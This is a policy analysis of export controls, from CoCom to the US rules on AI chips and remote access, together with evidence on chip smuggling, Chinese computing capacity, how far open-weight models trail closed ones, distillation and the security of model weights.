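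Soviet industry often made poor use of the foreign technology it obtained. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put those quotas at risk. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. They expect controls to work less well against China, whose companies have been much better at absorbing foreign technology.

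The third lesson is that controls can cause quarrels with allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies that were supplying a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. Yet trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of the members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a similar quarrel over China would involve much more money.

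CoCom's defenders judge it by the delay it caused. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. NATO was counting on better weapons to make up for smaller forces, so such a lead could have mattered a great deal in a war. The members also gave up relatively few sales to get this lead, because they traded so little with the Soviet bloc.

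*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that the controls plausibly helped, but it cannot separate their effect from that of Soviet inefficiency. The other estimates do not help much. Using documents that a KGB officer had passed to the West, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. If that is right, Western technology narrowed the gap by about six years, which is a good reason to withhold it, but CoCom had failed to do so. The CIA estimate of 1986 mentioned earlier put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight or nine years behind. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but they differ by two to five years, as much as the whole lead that Mountain was describing.

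The case that CoCom's controls caused delay is strongest for the 1960s, when its members agreed on a short list of goods with clear military uses and enforced it reasonably well. It is weakest for items such as personal computers in the 1980s, which a Soviet agent could buy in a shop.

### Foreign suppliers, copying and who pays

The four cases differ enough to help separate the properties that matter:

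| Case | Foreign supply | Ease of copying | Civilian market | Who bore much of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many products, but few popular programs with encryption built in | Very easy | Most computer users | Software companies and their customers |
| Satellites | A few capable European makers | Hard | Small and specialised | American satellite and parts makers |
| Intrusion tools | Companies in several countries | Easy once someone explains the method | Small, but defenders need the knowledge | Security researchers |
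| CoCom's machinery and electronics | Mostly the United States and its allies | Hard for Soviet industry | Large in the West, small in the Soviet bloc | Exporters, especially in allied countries |

A technology can be hard to copy and still be poorly suited to export control, as satellites were. China did not need to learn to build an American satellite if a European company would sell it one. Being hard to copy helps only when all the capable suppliers agree not to sell, as CoCom's members more or less did in the 1960s.

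Encryption was easy to copy and widely available abroad, but the controls still had some effect for several years because most people used whatever came with their software. The large civilian market made American products so common that restricting them affected the whole world, and it also increased the number of people whose data the restrictions left exposed. This kind of control does little to deny a technology to a few capable adversaries, since they are the most likely to look for something better.

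How long a control lasts depends partly on who bears the burden. American software companies could see the sales they were losing, and a bill to free encryption had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. Congress never passed it, but the Clinton administration loosened the rules anyway. The satellite industry, which had far fewer customers, waited fifteen years for looser rules. With a submarine propulsor, the navy that wants secrecy also bears most of the burden, through slower work and higher prices, so it has some reason to notice when the burden is too great. The officials who limited encryption had no such reason, because their agencies received the intercepted messages while companies such as the multinational in China had to deal with the stolen files.

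## Observed effects of the controls on AI chips

AI chips are closer than any other part of AI to the machine tools and electronics that CoCom controlled. A company that trains and runs large AI models needs thousands of specialised chips and has to keep buying as better ones appear, so a rival that smuggles in a few hundred is still thousands short. By comparison, a navy needs only a few large milling machines to make all its propellers, and anyone can copy an encryption program for free.

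This argument comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- Governments can detect it, because large AI systems run in data centres full of hardware.
- They can exclude people from it, because a chip in one company's data centre is not in another's.
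- They can measure it, in operations per second, memory and connection speed.
- Few companies supply it.

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of the leading AI chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Each of these is a chokepoint, and the Bucy task force would have called ASML's machines keystone equipment. But most of the suppliers are foreign, so the United States can use the chokepoints only with its allies' help or by applying its own rules to foreign goods made with American technology.

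Since 2024, chips have proved hard to track once they leave the factory, though they are easy to count there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three abilities that the controls depend on but do not provide: checking how buyers use chips after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

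### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its banned chips but exchanged data more slowly.

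In October 2023 the Bureau replaced its connection speed criterion with performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The change ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's computing power but very fast memory. In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

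Washington then reversed its policy twice. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China itself restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 Washington said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In January, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half of what American customers receive and require the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

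ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria, estimates what Chinese customers bought from Nvidia while each chip was legal. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Approximate number bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
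| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The H800 undermined the first set of rules, because each H800 counts as a full H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia had designed these chips to comply with the rules. The models, which people often cite as proof that controls fail, are therefore better evidence that the limit was badly chosen than of what a company can do without good chips.

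The conversion also makes the H20 look weaker than it is. Zakaria thinks it may be better than the H100 for inference (running a finished model), because inference depends heavily on fast memory. A limit on arithmetic therefore restricted training models more than running them.

### Renting computing power

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. The Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not mention renting. In May 2025 the Bureau called training models for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence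 work but did not impose a general ban, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. They planned to build models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. If the report is right, they got the benefit of the chips without bringing any into China.

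*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau's answer to this practice, took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). For each chip,

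TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how many H100s exceed the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Four of Nvidia's newest racks, with 72 chips each, also exceed it.

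A cluster of 758 H100s is small by current standards. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size at which American companies had to report a training run under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A Chinese company that kept its cluster below this size could still train smaller models. It could also run finished models in several unconnected data centres, since each answer needs only a few chips at a time. However, the rule does add up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share work.

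Exporters must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also removes an unenforced 2025 entry on model weights.

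The rule leaves out data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips inside them. The omission is large if Chinese companies rent much computing power there. In a January 2025 interview in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a top customer of Oracle and Google.

The Bureau's legal authority over remote access is also uncertain. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it control such access, but the bill has not become law. The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the Bureau wants companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves.

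### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the share of the world's AI computing power owned by Chinese companies had fallen to just over 5 per cent by the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Epoch, a research organisation, combined estimates of chip sales with company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of data centres. The figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rented abroad.

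Zakaria tried to include everything that Chinese companies could use:

| Source | H100 equivalents, central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

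If the world total is about 20 million, as Epoch estimates, China could use about 14 per cent. Most of the difference from Epoch's 5 per cent comes from adding smuggled and rented chips, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked from demand instead, estimating how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, without having seen Zakaria's number. He called his method less precise and warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancelled out.

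Rented computing power is the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria estimated it by adding up known Chinese projects abroad, such as a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and scaling up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. He doubted that Chinese companies could use it for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre during training, and the engineers in Malaysia reportedly brought their data with them.

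A government can change a rule to cut off customers who rent chips in foreign data centres, as the United States is now trying to do, but it cannot switch off chips already installed in Shenzhen. If the November rule works, China could lose access to much of the million H100 equivalents in Zakaria's estimate.

### Smuggling

The best-known early estimate of smuggling comes from a 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

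Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and arrives at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of what China had. Epoch made two estimates and blended them:

- For diversion, it listed the cases in indictments and news reports, reduced the total for allegations that might be false or chips that might never have arrived, and then increased it for smuggling that nobody detected. The central result was 530,000.
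- For resale, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. This gave 700,000.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100 equivalents, the true total would be 1.5 million at 10 per cent detection and just under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

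Two disputed cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest at least half the total did. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged the company. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. That gap is suspicious but does not show where the processors went.

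Trade records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large and involves a sensitive product. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records, and thought its count was almost certainly too low.

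Nvidia told the Financial Times that it has "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The indictments and the trade data make that hard to believe of the market as a whole. Nvidia's doubt that smuggled products make good data centres is more convincing, because the company does not service them and a buyer has to find other engineers when a large cluster breaks down.

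### Chinese chipmakers

The telecommunications company Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Official Nvidia exports had paused at the time, so this does not show that customers preferred Huawei.

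Zakaria estimates that China had acquired 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together worth about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other companies supplied most of the remaining 200,000. By these figures, the rated speed of a 910C is about three-quarters that of an H100 and less than a third that of Nvidia's later B200.

A chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how much useful work it does. If two chips have the same rating but one spends twice as long waiting for data, that one will take longer to train the same model. Software quality also matters. Zakaria calls Huawei's real performance an open question until it appears on ClusterMAX, an independent rating of computing clusters.

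A count of Chinese-designed chips also exaggerates China's independence if foreign factories made some of them. Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could design a chip and look for a foundry abroad to make it. The rule makes this harder by limiting the ways a foundry can show that a design falls outside the controls. Memory creates a similar problem, because a factory that makes plenty of processors still can't finish them without high-bandwidth memory.

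American chips also keep improving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in computing and memory performance and examines the gap that export denial could create. If the legal limit stays fixed, that gap grows with each generation. Nvidia's H20 had about a seventh of the H200's arithmetic power, and its B300 has more than three times the H200's, so the B300 has over twenty times the arithmetic power of the H20.

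### Lost sales and research

The most direct cost to American companies is lost sales. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 ban, according to Epoch. Losing that much revenue leaves a company with less to spend on its next chip, the same worry Ding and Dafoe had about makers of chipmaking machines. President Trump made a similar argument on the day the Bureau announced the November rule, saying of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing", CBS News reports in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

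China also contributed to the lost sales by continuing to restrict the H20 after the United States had allowed it again. To estimate the effect of the American controls, researchers would have to separate the sales that the United States blocked from those that China discouraged.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which doubts that chip controls can preserve a lasting lead, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation at the companies they affected. Those companies spent more on research and filed more patents, which the article takes as a sign that the controls strengthened them. However, research spending and patents measure effort better than success. A company that can no longer buy a component may spend heavily on designing its own and still end up with a worse one. A rise in spending also does not show what the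 company would have spent without the controls.

The same article argues that shortages pushed Chinese developers to find efficient ways to train models. This may be true, but a method that saves computing power also helps developers who have plenty of it. If DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the chips, an American company can use it to train a larger model.

### Do the controls limit Chinese AI or speed up substitution?

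People who think the controls limit how much AI China can train and run can point to the ownership figures. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, cites an estimate that if the United States exported no chips to China, it would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity. By Zakaria's count, which includes smuggled and rented chips, the rest of the world has only about six times as much as China. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that foreign chips matter a great deal to China, however it gets access to them.

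China's falling share of the world's AI computing power is weaker evidence of the controls' effect. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies raised their share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. They were spending so heavily that China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

Black-market prices are better evidence of scarcity. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much and give up Nvidia's technical support if Huawei offered enough equally good chips.

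Others think the controls mainly lead China to do without American suppliers. Sastry and colleagues noted that Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with an advanced chip made in China increased fears that the controls were speeding up Chinese chipmaking. They also noted the counterargument that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. Huawei's growth since then fits both accounts. The controls gave it customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Chinese policy was already promoting independence.

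The two effects can also occur together. A Chinese company might train less in 2026 for lack of chips and have a better domestic supplier in 2032 because of the orders it placed in the meantime. On the evidence so far, the shortage is easier to see than any lasting gain to Chinese chipmakers, but substitution takes longer to show. The following data would help to tell how large each effect is:

| Data | If controls mainly limit Chinese AI | If they mainly speed up substitution |
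|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders when H200s and Huawei chips are both freely on sale | Most companies choose H200s | Many companies stay with Huawei |
| Huawei and Nvidia chips tested on the same training job | Huawei's fall well short of their rating | Huawei's come close, and improve each year |
| Output of finished AI chips from factories in China | A lack of memory or equipment holds it back | It grows quickly without foreign parts |
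| Black-market prices of Nvidia chips | They stay high | They fall although supply has not increased |
| Research budgets of American suppliers | They keep up with those of similar firms that sell little in China | They fall behind |

Buyers' choices between H200s and Huawei chips would be the most informative evidence, because the buyers know the most about both and would be spending their own money. But both governments would have to let them choose. The records of rented computing power may improve sooner. Foreign data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so their applications should give the Bureau its first direct count of how much those companies rent.

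## Measurements of how quickly AI capabilities reach rivals

Chinese companies have far fewer AI chips than American ones, yet by mid-2026 their best models matched American models that were only four to eight months old. Most measurements of this lag compare open-weight models, which anyone may download, with closed models, which companies run on their own computers for customers to use over the internet. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are nearly the same.

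The lag is a rough guide to how long a lead in AI lasts. To judge whether secrecy would lengthen that lead, a government also has to know how rivals catch up. They might come up with the same idea themselves, read about it, hire someone who knows it, train on the leader's output, or steal the model.

### Four months or eight

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight AI models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule was generous to open models, because one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI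 required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

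The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a longer lag. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits a score to each model's results, on a scale where 400 extra points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months older.

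In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured only hacking skills. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

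The next table adds two results, one from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and one from an October finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | Many subjects | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 months |
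| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, but not easily to one they have never seen. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and kept some of the tests private. On its private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost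 a factor of two, which is about the ratio between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight. According to the same analysis, private tests can exaggerate the gap if an outside company runs the open model badly. CAISI avoided this by running the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

The size of the gap also depends on the capability measured. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows a much larger difference in the opposite direction. In July 2026 it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, a ranking of models' text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 had been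 tested on 41 flaws in a browser component and had failed to write an attack that could run the attacker's own code for any of them. The best American models succeeded on an average of 20.

All these figures measure how much older a closed model is than the open model that has just matched it, which may differ from the time open models will take to match today's best. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 equalled a model 3.4 months older on one index, with a score of 51, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI similarly warns that the speed with which open models matched earlier systems is not a reliable guide to how soon they will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded.

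### Why the lag does not measure secrecy

If an American company published all its methods on the day it released a model, a Chinese competitor would still have to train its own, which might take three months. If the measured lag is four to eight months, that leaves one to five months for other causes, including the chip shortage, the time needed to make a method work, and secrecy. This is only an illustration, since the competitor may have learned some of the methods and started before the release.

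Measuring from release dates also leaves out part of the lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to a speaker in ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, and released it in March 2023. Outsiders could not have included GPT-4 in their measurements during those seven months. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its figure may be too low for this reason as well.

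The history is some evidence that secrecy is not the main cause of the lag. The ChinaTalk speaker was already calling AI research "closed-door" in the GPT-4 era. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a coding benchmark called WeirdML, an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1-preview, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). DeepSeek still released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after o1-preview, although R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML. So the lag shrank during a secretive period in American AI research, though it might have shrunk faster if the companies had published everything.

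Benchmarks can also fail to measure what customers care about. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By that standard, open models in early 2025 were behind by much more than the four months measured on benchmarks.

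### Having the same idea

Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its models, some using several times less computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released theirs on 20 January 2025. The two companies had used similar training methods, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

These discoveries were not fully independent, because everyone knew that OpenAI had succeeded. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted after someone had run it. He also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. The Corson panel made the same point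 about the atomic bomb, arguing that the most useful fact about a technology may be that it works.

Companies sometimes release similar models too close together for one to be a response to the other. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of a new Claude Opus model. Fast Company Middle East reported that people on social media called GLM-5 a cheap alternative, but that there was no suggestion of copying. Training a large model takes more than a week, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. The models were less similar than the comments implied, since Epoch's index puts GLM-5 about nine points below Claude Opus 4.6.

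Counting how often competing AI companies independently make the same discovery, as researchers have done for software flaws, would require dated internal records from several companies. Estimates of algorithmic progress are a substitute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. An algorithmic insight (a better way to build or train a model) that halves the computing power needed is therefore worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress, if nobody else finds it sooner.

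This rate is too slow to explain how Chinese companies keep up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. Six months of ordinary progress would have reduced the computing power needed by about 40 per cent, but Moonshot apparently used over 90 per cent less than OpenAI. Some of this difference may be error, because Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and K2.5 may do better on public tests than in general use. Moonshot's researchers may also have been unusually inventive. But the gap is large enough that Moonshot probably got some help from other companies' work.

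### Papers and people

Chinese laboratories publish a good deal, so ideas move in both directions. For example, American companies can use two methods DeepSeek has described, one that reduces the memory a model needs while running and one that reduces the computation needed to train it to reason. Ho points out that if both sides benefit equally from the same technique, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. Copying helps the follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does.

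Researchers who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising experiments failed, because no company puts that in a paper. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. However, higher pay draws researchers to the leading companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek even after Ho adjusts for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

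Ho doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. His best evidence is that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies behind the leaders, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could simply learn the leaders' methods from papers and new employees, they wouldn't need to run so many experiments.

### Learning from a rival's answers

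Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The company that does it writes or collects a large number of prompts, sends them to the stronger model, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones and trains its own model to make the remaining answers more likely. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the training reduces the sum

−Σ log *p*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

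where *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to the token the stronger one actually wrote. The company needs no access to the stronger model's weights or to the method that produced them. Google has complained about customers who send prompts designed to extract a model's reasoning as well as its answers, since the reasoning teaches more.

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models built by Alibaba and published the results. The next table gives the scores on a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

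| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large version kept most of R1's ability, but the small one lost more than half. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this kind of training. Ho thinks distillation might reduce the computing power a company needs by a factor of several across a broad range of tasks, though probably not by a factor of ten. That makes it the most plausible explanation he considered for how companies with few chips keep up, but he calls the evidence patchy.

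In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that it had identified the companies from network addresses and other account data. According to Ho, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount that was enough to distil R1. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentioned the accusation as a sign that the model might derive partly from American technology.

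If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, their records are good evidence of who asked the questions, but not of how much the answers improved the Chinese models. To measure that improvement, a researcher would need to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, or see the training records in Beijing. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

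Kimi K3's weak hacking results are an indirect clue about distillation, which the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests as a possible explanation. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a distiller would collect few useful answers. Ho also notes that reasoning in varied situations usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. But the test results alone cannot rule out that Moonshot simply concentrated on other skills.

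Classification would do little against distillation, which requires only the outputs customers receive. A company can stop distillation by finding and banning the accounts that do it, hiding the model's reasoning, or limiting its best model to selected customers, though the last option loses sales.

### Stealing the weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, and the weights are just a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a closed model of that size in about six hours:

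2.8 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 125 million bytes per second ≈ 22,400 seconds

The fifty terabytes that hackers took from Pentagon servers would be enough space for seventeen such files. After that theft, China still had to learn how to make a jet engine, whereas a stolen model needs no factory and works exactly as well as the original. The thief needs chips to run it, but three servers with eight Nvidia H200s each would have enough memory to hold it. Serving millions of customers would take vastly more chips, so chip controls are better at limiting what a thief can do with a model than at keeping the thief from getting one.

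In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta was not protecting Llama as a military secret, so the leak is weak evidence about the security of today's best models.

RAND, the American research institute, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at each level should be able to resist the following attackers:

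1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. The same agencies' highest-priority operations.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that leading AI laboratories were at or just below level 3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. If the report is right, a foreign intelligence service could probably steal a leading model without making the theft a top priority.

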